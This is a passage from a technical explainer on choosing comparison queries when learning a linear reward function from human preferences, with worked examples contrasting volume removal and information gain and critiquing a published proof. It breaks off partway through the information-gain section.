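# Criteria for choosing which question to ask when learning a reward function: information gain, volume removal and determinantal diversity

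## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from the person's actions or answers, rather than from an objective that a programmer wrote in advance. The system learns a reward function, which gives each possible behaviour a number that is higher the more the person would like that behaviour. A robot arm, a simulated car or a language model can then search for behaviour that scores well. In one common version, the person only answers questions of the form "which of these two do you prefer?", called queries. A person will usually answer a few dozen queries at most in one sitting, but the number of possible queries is practically endless, so a program needs a rule for choosing the next one. Several such rules exist, all based on the same model of how people answer.

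### Why people compare instead of scoring

People find it hard to say how much numerical reward a trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in one run) should get, such as how many points a lane change deserves. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives this reason for not asking people for scores, and much of the later robotics work follows its formulation of the problem. Ratings also put a heavier mental load on people than comparisons do, according to *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning.

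Another option is for the person to demonstrate the task. This works badly when the robot has many joints, and what people prefer tends to differ from what they demonstrate (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*). For example, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) cites research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. With language models, too, a person can often compare two responses much more easily than write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In operations research, *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) describes picking a favourite from a small set as a robust and efficient way to learn one person's preferences.

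The drawback of comparisons is that each one carries very little information. A demonstration contains an action for every moment of the run, whereas a comparison contains only one choice between two things, so it matters a lot which two the person sees.

### The linear reward and the feature difference

The simplest reward function is a weighted sum:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory and $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe it. For a driving simulator, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh use the distance to the closest lane, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to the other vehicle. The reward weights $w$ determine how much each feature raises or lowers the reward. A programmer chooses the features beforehand, so learning the reward function means learning $w$. If the person cares about hard braking but braking is not among the features,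 answering more questions will not add it.

Now take two trajectories, A and B. A person with weights $w$ prefers A exactly when $w\cdot\phi(A)$ is larger than $w\cdot\phi(B)$, which is the same as saying that $w\cdot\psi$ is positive, where

$$\psi = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$$

is the feature difference. Suppose there are only two features, speed and distance to the other car, and A scores (0.9, 0.2) while B scores (0.5, 0.7). Then $\psi$ = (0.4, −0.5). Someone with weights (0.9, 0.3), who mostly wants to get there fast, has $w\cdot\psi$ = 0.21 and prefers A. Someone with weights (0.3, 0.9) has $w\cdot\psi$ = −0.33 and prefers B.

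In a linear model, a query affects learning only through $\psi$, so two different pairs of trajectories with the same $\psi$ are equivalent queries. Whatever A and B have in common cancels out, as does any constant added to every reward. Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise answers can identify only differences in reward, not its absolute level. The equation $w\cdot\psi = 0$ defines a flat surface through the origin of the space of weights, and an error-free answer shows which side of it the person's weights lie on.

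### The logistic choice model

People do not answer without error, so the model needs a probability for each answer. The usual choice is the logistic model, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{A} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w\cdot\psi)}$$

If the two options are equally good, $w\cdot\psi$ is 0 and the person picks A with probability 0.5. At $w\cdot\psi$ = 1 the probability is 0.73, and at 3 it is 0.95. Mistakes are therefore common when the options are nearly equal and rare when one is much better. The model assumes that real people err in this pattern, and any errors in the model carry over to every criterion that relies on it.

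Without noise, $w$ and $2w$ describe the same preferences, so Bıyık and colleagues restrict the search to weights of length at most 1. But under the logistic model, doubling $w$ also doubles $w\cdot\psi$ and makes the person more consistent, so the length of $w$ sets the noise level. Bıyık handles this by multiplying the reward by a separate rationality coefficient. At zero the person chooses at random, and at very large values the person almost never errs.

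The same mathematics can apply to a language model. The features are then the numbers inside the network that represent a prompt and a response. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, compared with four in the driving simulator. If those features stay fixed, fitting $w$ is a logistic regression on feature differences.

### Updating beliefs, and why samples stand in for them

Plain logistic regression returns one best guess for $w$. That is not enough for choosing queries, because a program that wants to reduce uncertainty has to keep track of which weights are still plausible. So the robotics work uses Bayes' rule. Before any answers there is a prior distribution $p(w)$, and after an answer

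$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood of each answer. Each candidate $w$ gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the person's answers. This assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and $w$, so it ignores fatigue and any influence from earlier questions.

The product of a flat prior over a ball and ten logistic curves pointing in ten directions has no standard formula. Researchers therefore represent the posterior by a large number of samples, typically drawn with a Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of weights. At each point the algorithm proposes a step. It always takes the step if the new weights are more probable, and sometimes takes it if they are less probable. The chance of accepting a less probable step is set so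 that, in the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so it does not need the unknown constant omitted by the ∝ sign.

Biyik and colleagues keep 1,000 samples by default. Any average over the posterior can then be approximated by an average over these samples. For example, one can estimate the probability that the next answer is A by taking the mean of $P(\text{A}\mid w)$ over the samples. Only while sampling, they replace the logistic curve with $\min(1, \exp(w\cdot\psi))$ for an answer of A, because this is faster. This approximation is cruder than the logistic model because it gives the same likelihood to every $w$ that agrees with the answer, however narrowly.

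Sampling also explains why much of this literature uses linear rewards. Bıyık notes that the theory allows a deep neural network as the reward function, but Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

To compare queries one needs a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. Entropy is the standard one:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

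Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and four equally likely reward functions have 2 bits.

The answer to a pairwise query takes one of two values, so it provides at most 1 bit of information. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh give this limit as the reason for choosing queries carefully. Poorly chosen queries provide far less than 1 bit. Identifying one reward function among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, so it requires at least ten answers, even if the person never errs and every query splits the remaining candidates in half.

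### Choosing one query at a time

Ideally, one would plan the whole sequence of queries in advance. The best query at each step depends on the answers so far, so the plan is a tree. For ten queries with two possible answers each, a full plan must specify 1,023 queries, one for every history of answers that could arise. With only 100 candidate queries, there are 100 to the power of 1,023 possible plans. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

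Practical methods are greedy, meaning they choose each query without accounting for how it could make a better later query possible. The program scores every candidate query with an acquisition criterion, using only the current posterior, and asks the person the highest-scoring one. It then updates the posterior with the answer and repeats the process.

This sounds short-sighted, and in general greedy choices can go badly wrong. They do well when the quantity they add up has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Write $f(S)$ for the value of a set of queries $S$. Then $f$ is submodular if, whenever $S$ is contained in a larger set $T$ and $q$ is a query outside both,

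$$f(S\cup\{q\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T\cup\{q\}) - f(T)$$

For example, suppose one query rules out candidates 1 and 2 and another rules out candidates 2 and 3. The second query eliminates two candidates if asked alone but only one if asked after the first.

Volume removal measures how much probability mass the answers eliminate. Because this criterion is submodular, choosing queries greedily has a performance guarantee, which Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, take from the 2017 work of Sadigh and colleagues. Greedy querying removes at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would remove, provided it may ask $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many queries. For example, asking about three times as many queries is enough to remove at least 95 percent of that volume.

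This guarantee is reassuring but weaker than it looks, because the proof does not account for errors from sampling or imperfect optimisation. It also applies only to the criterion's own score, so if that score measures the wrong thing, greedy selection will still efficiently increase it. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for information gain, so guarantees of this type cannot settle which criterion is better.

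### The alignment measure

Experiments need a score for the learned weights, and many of them use the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weight vectors. The field calls this number alignment:

$$m = \frac{w_{\text{true}}\cdot \hat w}{\lVert w_{\text{true}}\rVert\,\lVert \hat w\rVert}$$

Here $\hat w$ is usually the posterior mean. A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means the system has learned the opposite of what the person wants. Because the cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths, it does not measure how spread out the posterior is around $\hat w$.

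Computing alignment requires knowing $w_{\text{true}}$, which is possible only when the person is simulated. In a typical experiment, *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) generated 200 random weight vectors, used 100 for tuning and the other 100 for testing, and compared methods by their alignment after 30 queries. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also reports alignment for simulated users, but in its user studies participants instead watched two trajectories, each optimised for the weights that one method had learned, and said which they preferred.

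A high alignment also does not guarantee good behaviour. If the true weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the learned weights are (0.6, 0.8), their alignment is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. When the robot chooses between behaviours with features (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the first scores higher under both sets of weights, so no reward is lost. When it chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the learned weights lead it to choose (0, 1), which is worth 0.6 to the person, although (1, 0) is worth 0.8. The person then loses a quarter of the achievable reward.

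*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) makes this objection in general form and adds two measures. Relative reward compares the reward collected by optimising for the learned weights with the reward collected by optimising for the true ones (0.75 in the bad case above). Log-likelihood measures how probable the person's choices are under the learned model. It can be computed without the true weights, but its value means little on its own and is mainly useful for ranking methods.

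*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) compares a person's ranking of sets of trajectories with the ranking that a reward function induces, instead of comparing weight vectors. This works for real people and for rewards of any form. The older experiments on query selection mostly report the cosine, so their results concern the direction of the weight vector.

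### Four reward functions and four questions

To keep the example small enough to compute by hand, suppose that only four reward functions are possible, $w_1$ to $w_4$, all equally likely. They stand in for the 1,000 samples in a real system. The program can ask the person any of four questions, and the table gives the probability that the person picks the first option under each reward function.

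| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (two near-identical options) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Question 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Question 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Three features are enough to produce these numbers from the linear logistic model. Let the weights be (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2), (−1, 1, 2) and (−1, −1, 0). Let the feature difference be 2.94 times (1, 0, 0) for question 2, 2.94 times (0, 1, 0) for question 3, and 2.94 times (½, ½, ½) for question 4. Every $w\cdot\psi$ then comes to either 2.94 or −2.94, which the logistic curve turns into 0.95 or 0.05. For question 1 the feature difference is practically zero. (To keep the weights within length 1, one can shrink them all and stretch the feature differences by the same factor. The probabilities do not change.)

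Suppose the program asks question 4 and the person picks the first option. Each reward function has a prior probability of 0.25. Multiplying by the likelihoods in the last row gives 0.2375 for each of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and 0.0125 for $w_4$. Their sum, 0.725, is also the probability that the program would have assigned to this answer beforehand. Dividing by 0.725 gives posterior probabilities of 0.328 for each of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and 0.017 for $w_4$. The answer nearly eliminates $w_4$ but does not separate the other three, because all three gave it the same likelihood.

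A greedy program still needs a criterion for ranking the four questions, and there are three main families. Volume removal selects the query whose answer will eliminate the most probability mass, on average, from the set of candidate reward functions. Information gain selects the query whose answer will reduce the entropy of the posterior the most on average. Determinantal criteria score a whole set of queries at once by the determinant of a matrix, which is large when the queries differ and close to zero when they are redundant.

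## Volume removal

In the simplest case of volume removal, the person answering never makes mistakes, so each answer lets the program discard every candidate on one side of the plane $w\cdot\psi = 0$. The best question is the one whose plane cuts the remaining candidates in half. If the cut is lopsided, the true weights are probably in the larger piece, so the answer usually removes only the smaller one.

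### Halving the set of candidates

With two features, the direction of $w$ is an angle, which can lie anywhere in a 360-degree range before the first question. One answer leaves 180 degrees, the answer to a well-placed second question leaves 90, and ten halvings leave about a third of a degree.

In machine learning, the version space is the set of candidates that agree with every answer so far. Generalised binary search always asks the question that splits this set most evenly. Ordinary binary search can split an alphabetical list in the middle because the list is ordered. Reward functions have no such order, and there may be no question that splits them exactly in half, so the program picks the question that comes closest. Market researchers use the same idea to find out how much each feature of a product matters to a buyer. In their polyhedral methods, the buyer's choices define a polyhedron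 of possible weights for the features, and the next question should cut it roughly in half, across its longest axis.

The longest axis matters because a set with a tiny volume can still be very long. Suppose there are three features, and in every question so far the two options had the same value of the third. All the planes therefore contain the third axis. Ten perfect halvings leave a thin wedge with 1/1,024 of the original volume, but the wedge still contains weights close to (0, 0, 1) and weights close to (0, 0, −1), so the answers don't determine whether the person likes or dislikes the third feature. A question about that feature and a question that only makes the wedge thinner would both halve its volume, so a criterion based only on volume ranks them equally.

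In the example with four reward functions, if the person never makes errors, every probability of 0.95 becomes 1 and every 0.05 becomes 0. Questions 2 and 3 then each rule out two of the four candidates, whatever the answer. Question 4 rules out one candidate with probability 3/4 and three with probability 1/4, an average of 1.5. Question 1 rules out none if its two options are exactly the same. Ranking the questions by the average number of candidates they rule out therefore gives the order one would want.

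### Removing probability instead of candidates

People make mistakes, and under the logistic model an answer makes some candidates less probable but never rules one out completely. When Sadigh and colleagues applied the idea to robot trajectories in 2017, they therefore gave every candidate a weight and measured how much weight an answer removes. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), defines the volume as the integral of the unnormalised probability distribution over $w$.

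"Unnormalised" means before the final division in Bayes' rule. At that point an answer $a$ has shrunk the total from 1 to $p(a)$, the probability that the program gave to this answer in advance. The volume that answer $a$ removes is the difference:

$$\int \big[\,p(w) - p(w)\,P(a\mid w)\,\big]\,dw \;=\; 1 - p(a)$$

The program does not know the answer yet, so it averages over the possible answers, each with its own probability:

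$$V \;=\; \sum_a p(a)\,\big(1-p(a)\big) \;=\; 1 - \sum_a p(a)^2$$

With two answers, the expected volume removed is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the person picks the first option. It is largest when $p$ is 0.5, where it equals 0.5. With $K$ options, the largest possible value is $1 - 1/K$.

The candidates affect $V$ only through the predicted probability of each answer. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore compare the criterion to uncertainty sampling, an older rule that selects the question whose answer the program is least able to predict.

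For the four questions, $p$ is the average of a row of the table: 0.5 for the first three questions and 0.725 for question 4. The scores are

$$V = 0.5,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.399$$

Question 1 therefore ties for first place, even though the program cannot learn anything from the answer. It ranks above question 4, whose answer nearly settles whether $w_4$ is the right reward function. The next table shows where the removed half comes from when the person picks the first option.

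| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After question 1, before dividing | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| After question 2, before dividing | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.5 |

Both answers remove half of the total probability. The answer to question 2 removes nearly all of it from $w_3$ and $w_4$, whereas the answer to question 1 removes the same amount from every candidate. After question 1, dividing by 0.5 therefore gives a posterior equal to the prior.

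Cuong and colleagues used the same formula in 2013 for active learning in general, calling it the maximum Gibbs error criterion. A Gibbs classifier predicts by drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and using it. Its expected error rate on a question is the probability that two independent draws give different answers, which is $1-\sum_a p(a)^2$. This helps explain the problem with question 1. Any two reward functions drawn from the posterior will give different answers to it half the time, but only because each simulated answer is a coin toss.

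### What the guarantee for greedy selection covers

The submodularity condition in the previous section applies to fixed sets of queries. Here each query depends on earlier answers, so the proof needs an adaptive version of the condition, which Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause supplied in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2011). Their condition is that the expected gain from a given query never rises as answers accumulate. A second condition, adaptive monotonicity, is that the expected gain is never negative.

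It is not hard to check that volume removal meets both conditions when there are two possible answers. Write $P(h)$ for the probability of the history $h$ so far, which is also the volume that is left. If the next query has answers A and B, the volume that it will remove on average is

$$\frac{2\,P(h,\text{A})\,P(h,\text{B})}{P(h,\text{A})+P(h,\text{B})}$$

The expected gain cannot be negative. The expression $xy/(x+y)$ gets larger when either $x$ or $y$ does. Adding answers to the history multiplies $P(h,\text{A})$ and $P(h,\text{B})$ by further probabilities, which cannot increase them, so the expected gain falls or stays the same.

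Golovin and Krause's result then implies that $l$ greedy queries remove, on average, at least a fraction $1-e^{-l/k}$ of the volume that the best adaptive strategy removes with $k$ queries. When $l = k$, this fraction is about 63 percent. Setting $l = k\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ makes it $1-\varepsilon$, as in Sadigh's statement of the theorem.

The theorem ignores errors from sampling and optimisation, and it assumes that the program updates with the logistic likelihood and that the person's errors follow the same likelihood. The set of available questions also limits how much volume can be removed. A feature difference $\psi$ is usable only if two real trajectories produce it, starting from the same state with the other cars doing the same things. If the usable differences are poor, even the best question removes little volume.

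Even when all its assumptions hold, the guarantee does not ensure that the program learns anything. Suppose a program asks ten questions, each with two identical options. Every answer halves the unnormalised volume, so ten answers remove 99.9 percent of it. No other strategy can remove more in expectation. The expected volume removed is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all 1,024 possible histories, which is largest when the histories are equally likely, as they are here. The program therefore achieves the optimum that the theorem uses as its benchmark, yet it has learned nothing. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* acknowledges that, because the volume is unnormalised, the guarantee "does not say much about the learning performance".

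### The theorem about identical options

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues turned this defect into a theorem: a query whose $K$ options are all the same trajectory is a global optimum of volume removal. The proof takes two steps. The predicted probabilities of the $K$ answers add up to 1, and for any such numbers

$$\sum_a p(a)^2 \;=\; \frac1K + \sum_a\Big(p(a)-\frac1K\Big)^2 \;\ge\; \frac1K$$

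so $V$ can never exceed $1-1/K$. If all the options are identical, the choice model gives each of them probability $1/K$ under every reward function. Hence $p(a)=1/K$ for every answer, and $V$ reaches its upper limit.

Identical options would be easy to filter out, but nearly identical ones are a bigger problem because they score almost as well. If $w\cdot\psi$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 for every plausible $w$, the predicted probability lies between 0.475 and 0.525, and $V$ is at least 0.498. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, when all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally plausible. To split the range in half, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. An error-free person's answer would provide a full bit of information, but a real person cannot tell the two speeds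 apart.

#### A slip in the printed proof

The proof that Bıyık and colleagues printed is not quite the one above. They write the objective as an expectation over answers and over reward functions, and this notation has two possible readings. In the formula that their program computes from samples, the average over reward functions comes first and the squaring second. In the proof it is the other way round:

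$$\underbrace{1-\sum_a \Big(\mathbb{E}_w\,P(a\mid w)\Big)^2}_{\text{the sampled objective}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{1-\mathbb{E}_w\sum_a P(a\mid w)^2}_{\text{the printed proof}}$$

The right-hand expression is lower than the left-hand one by the variance of $P(a\mid w)$ across reward functions, summed over the answers, because the average of a square exceeds the square of an average by the variance. The left-hand expression is the probability that two answers to the question differ when each is generated from an independently drawn reward function. The right-hand expression is the same probability when both answers are generated from a single drawn reward function, so it measures how undecided the person would be.

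In the running example the gap is large. Under the right-hand expression, question 1 scores 0.5, while questions 2, 3 and 4 each score 0.095. A program that maximised this expression would favour useless questions.

The theorem is true despite the mix-up. The bound $\sum_a P(a\mid w)^2 \ge 1/K$ holds for each $w$ separately, so the right-hand expression cannot exceed $1-1/K$ either, and identical options reach that limit under both readings. The two readings differ in which other questions reach it. Bıyık and colleagues describe an easy question, where half of the reward functions make one answer almost certain and the other half make the other answer almost certain, and say that it is also a global optimum. This is true of the sampled objective, up to rounding, but the same question scores close to zero under the expression in the proof.

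The 2020 journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, repeats the step uncorrected. But it writes the objective as an integral of the prior minus the unnormalised posterior for a given answer, which supports the first reading, and it now calls identical options "a" global solution rather than "the" global solution. The earlier paper by Bıyık and Sadigh makes a similar slip in notation when it describes the criterion as maximising the entropy of the answer conditional on $w$. In the standard sense, that entropy would again measure the person's own indecision, not the program's uncertainty about the answer.

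#### The worst answer or the average answer

The original objective also differs from the one in the theorem. Both Sadigh's thesis and Bıyık and Sadigh's paper choose the query that removes the most volume under the less favourable of the two answers:

$$\max_\psi\; \min\big\{\,1-p(\text{A}),\; 1-p(\text{B})\,\big\}$$

Bıyık and Sadigh justify the minimum as protection against whichever answer the person gives. With two answers, the change does not affect how questions are ranked. Since $p(\text{A})$ and $p(\text{B})$ add up to 1, the objective equals the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, where $p = p(\text{A})$, and Sadigh points out that this is largest exactly where $2p(1-p)$ is. The theorem about identical options therefore also applies to the worst-answer version.

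With three or more options, the worst-answer and average versions can rank questions differently. For example, if one question has predicted probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another has (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), the first scores higher on the worst-answer version, by 0.5 to 0.45, and the second scores higher on the average version, by 0.596 to 0.5. Identical options still maximize both.

#### A likelihood that changes the result

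A third difference matters more. In place of the logistic likelihood, the thesis and the 2018 paper both use the cruder function already mentioned as a sampling shortcut:

$$f(w) = \min\big(1,\; \exp(\pm\, w\cdot\psi)\big)$$

The sign is plus if the person chose A and minus if the person chose B. Sadigh uses the substitute because it makes sampling easier. The random walk that samples from the posterior should start at a point of high probability. With the logistic curve, finding the most probable point requires solving an optimisation problem. The substitute always has its maximum at $w=0$, so the walk can start there. It is also log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward, and efficient algorithms exist for sampling from log-concave distributions.

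If the two options are identical, $w\cdot\psi$ is 0, so $f$ equals 1 for both answers and every $w$, and neither answer removes any volume. Identical options therefore score 0, the lowest possible value. The theorem then fails at its first step because the two "probabilities" add up to 2 instead of 1.

The table compares the four questions under each version of the objective.

| Version | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
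|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, average answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.399 |
| Logistic, worst answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Expression in the printed proof | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Substitute likelihood, worst answer | 0 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.237 |

Only the last row puts the questions in a sensible order. The substitute also penalises options that are similar but not identical. If question 2's $\psi$ had the same direction but were much shorter, so that $w\cdot\psi$ was 0.1 or −0.1, the question would score 0.048 instead of 0.474. Under the logistic version, its score would stay at 0.5.

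Much depends on whether the substitute for the logistic curve enters the objective or only the sampler, and the sources do not settle this. Sadigh introduces it as a replacement for the update function and uses the same symbol for that function in the objective. Bıyık and Sadigh present it as a way to speed up sampling, which suggests that the objective keeps the logistic curve, but they too use one symbol for both. The 2024 batch paper by Biyik, Anari and Sadigh uses the substitute only for sampling.

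The theorem covers every version that scores queries with the logistic likelihood, whether by the average or by the worst answer, but not a version that scores them with the substitute. The proofs of the greedy guarantee do not cover the substitute either. Sadigh's proof assumes the logistic update, and Bıyık and Sadigh's explicitly ignores the error that the approximation causes. The guarantee has therefore been proved only for the versions in which identical options are optimal.

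### Why the method worked anyway

Despite all this, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method learned a driving reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues attribute this success to the method's non-convex objective. Such an objective can have many separate peaks, which is normally a drawback. The original program builds each question from scratch by adjusting the controls of the two simulated cars, using a quasi-Newton method that follows the objective's slope uphill and stops where it levels off. If it starts from two quite different trajectories, it will often stop before they have become the same, so a better optimiser might have produced worse questions.

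This is plausible for a search of that kind, but it is probably not the whole explanation. It suggests that the search gets stuck on informative questions because they are lower local maxima, but question 2 scores exactly as high as question 1, so the starting point of the search determines which one the person sees. If the prior is uniform over a ball, the logistic version of the criterion initially gives every possible question the same score, because each $w$ has an equally probable $-w$ that gives the opposite answer, which makes $p$ equal to 0.5.

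The explanation also does not fit the later experiments very well. In their main simulations, Bıyık and colleagues generate 500,000 random questions in advance and take the one with the best score, rather than searching for a peak. The worst case, a question with two identical trajectories, is very unlikely to appear in such a pool. Near-identical pairs can still appear, and in their user study volume removal produced several questions whose options people could not tell apart. If the substitute likelihood did enter the original objective, that would explain the early success more simply, because the program would have been favoring dissimilar options all along.

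### Asking about two reward functions that disagree

Another way to avoid similar options is to start from reward functions instead of trajectories. *APReL* by Bıyık and colleagues describes such a method, from Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer. The method searches for two weight vectors that are both probable given the answers so far and that disagree with each other as much as possible. It has to trade these two goals off against each other. A planner then computes the best trajectory for each weight vector, and the person compares the two trajectories.

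Suppose the program picks one $w$ that puts most weight on speed and another that puts most weight on distance to other cars. The person sees one car that drives as fast as it sensibly can and one that keeps well back. The options differ because each is the best behaviour under a different reward function. They are the same only if one trajectory is best under both, which can happen when the program chooses from a small set of trajectories. *APReL* uses a predefined set instead of a planner.

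In its original form, the method needs two rounds of planning for each pair of weight vectors it turns into a question, and it works only for questions with two options. It also compares only two reward functions at a time and doesn't account for how the rest of the posterior would split. In the running example, $w_1$ and $w_4$ are a natural pair to compare because their weights are exact opposites. Questions 2, 3 and 4 all separate that pair equally well, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. But question 4 puts $w_2$ and $w_3$ on the same side as $w_1$, so its likelier answer leaves three candidates, while questions 2 and 3 leave two. Volume removal accounts for that difference. Adding a third answer, "about equal", is a smaller change that also breaks the tie, because the three answers are no longer equally likely when the options are identical.

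## Information gain

Volume removal fails on near-identical options because its score depends only on how probable each answer is, not on whether the answer would change the posterior. Information gain measures that change directly, as the expected reduction in the posterior's entropy.

### Two forms of the same quantity

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, credit the measure to Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for valuing experiments. MacKay applied it in 1992 to the choice of training data. For a query with possible answers $a$, the definition is

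$$I(w;a) \;=\; H(w) \;-\; \sum_a p(a)\,H(w\mid a)$$

Here $H(w)$ is the entropy of the current posterior and $H(w\mid a)$ is its entropy after the answer $a$.

The average over possible answers matters because a single answer can leave the program more uncertain than before. Suppose the program gives one reward function probability 0.9 and another 0.1, an entropy of 0.469 bits. If the person gives an answer that had probability 0.1 under the first function and 0.9 under the second, both functions end up with probability 0.5 and the entropy rises to 1 bit. But this answer had only an 18 percent chance, and the other answer would have cut the entropy to 0.095 bits. The entropy therefore falls by 0.211 bits on average, and this average fall is never negative for any question.

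To get the second form, write both entropies as averages of logarithms and combine them:

$$I(w;a) \;=\; \sum_a\int p(w)\,P(a\mid w)\,\log_2\frac{p(w\mid a)}{p(w)}\,dw$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $P(a\mid w)/p(a)$. Substituting it and splitting the logarithm gives

$$I(w;a) \;=\; H(a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_w\,H(a\mid w)$$

Houlsby and colleagues used this second form in 2011. It is much easier to compute than the first, which needs a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query. For a pool of 500,000 pairwise queries, the first form would require a million posteriors. The second needs only the current posterior and the entropy of a binary answer.

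### What each term does

The first term, $H(a)$, is the predictive entropy, which is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second term is the average entropy of the answer when the weights are known, so it measures how undecided the person would be. A question scores well if the program cannot predict the answer but a person with any of the plausible weights would answer without much hesitation. Information gain therefore favours the easy questions that Bıyık and colleagues describe, without an extra term for easiness.

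If all the options are identical, the two terms are equal and the score is zero, the lowest possible value. Nearly identical options score close to zero. If question 2 in the running example had a much shorter feature difference, so that $w\cdot\psi$ was 0.1 or −0.1, its score would be 0.0018 bits, and the program would need more than 500 such questions to learn one bit.

Without the second term, the criterion becomes uncertainty sampling, which picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, tested how much the second term matters. Their program had to identify which of four economic theories describes how a person chooses between two lotteries. They simulated 1,000 people whose choices followed a logistic curve. Information gain did better than asking random questions, but uncertainty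 sampling and generalised binary search did significantly worse. Uncertainty sampling can do worse than random because it favours questions where the person is close to indifferent, since those answers are the least predictable.

The second term is only as accurate as the choice model. Under the logistic model, a comparison counts as easy whenever $w\cdot\psi$ is far from zero, even if the person finds the two videos hard to follow.

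### Scoring the four questions

Every probability in the table for questions 2, 3 and 4 is 0.95 or 0.05, so a person with any of the four reward functions has the same answer entropy:

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 = 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

For question 1, the entropy of the answer given the reward function is 1 bit, because the person is equally likely to choose either option. The predictive entropy is calculated from the predicted probability of the first option.

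| | Predicted probability of the first option | Predictive entropy | Average entropy given $w$ | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Question 4 | 0.725 | 0.849 | 0.286 | 0.562 |

(The last row looks off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

The first form gives the same result for question 4. The prior entropy is 2 bits. If the person picks the first option, three candidates have probability 0.328 each, and the entropy is 1.683 bits. If the person picks the second, the probability of $w_4$ rises to 0.864 and the entropy drops to 0.791 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.725 × 1.683 + 0.275 × 0.791 = 1.438 bits, so the information gain is 0.562 bits, most of which comes from the less likely second answer.

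Suppose the program asks question 2 and the person picks the first option. Asking it again has an expected information gain of only 0.167 bits, which is above zero because the person may have made a mistake. Question 3 still has an expected gain of 0.714 bits, so the program asks it next.

### Estimating the score from samples

With $M$ samples $w_1,\dots,w_M$ from the posterior, the estimate of the information gain is

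$$\hat I \;=\; \frac1M\sum_a\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(a\mid w_i)\,\log_2\frac{P(a\mid w_i)}{\bar p(a)}, \qquad \bar p(a)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}P(a\mid w_j)$$

Scoring a query with $K$ options on $M$ samples takes $M\times K$ likelihoods, the same order of work as volume removal. With 1,000 samples and a pool of 500,000 candidate queries, the program evaluates the logistic curve 500 million times before each question. It can reuse the same samples for every candidate.

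The program can sum over the answers exactly because there are only a few of them. Hartmann and colleagues note that the mean squared error then falls in proportion to $1/M$, as in ordinary sampling, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

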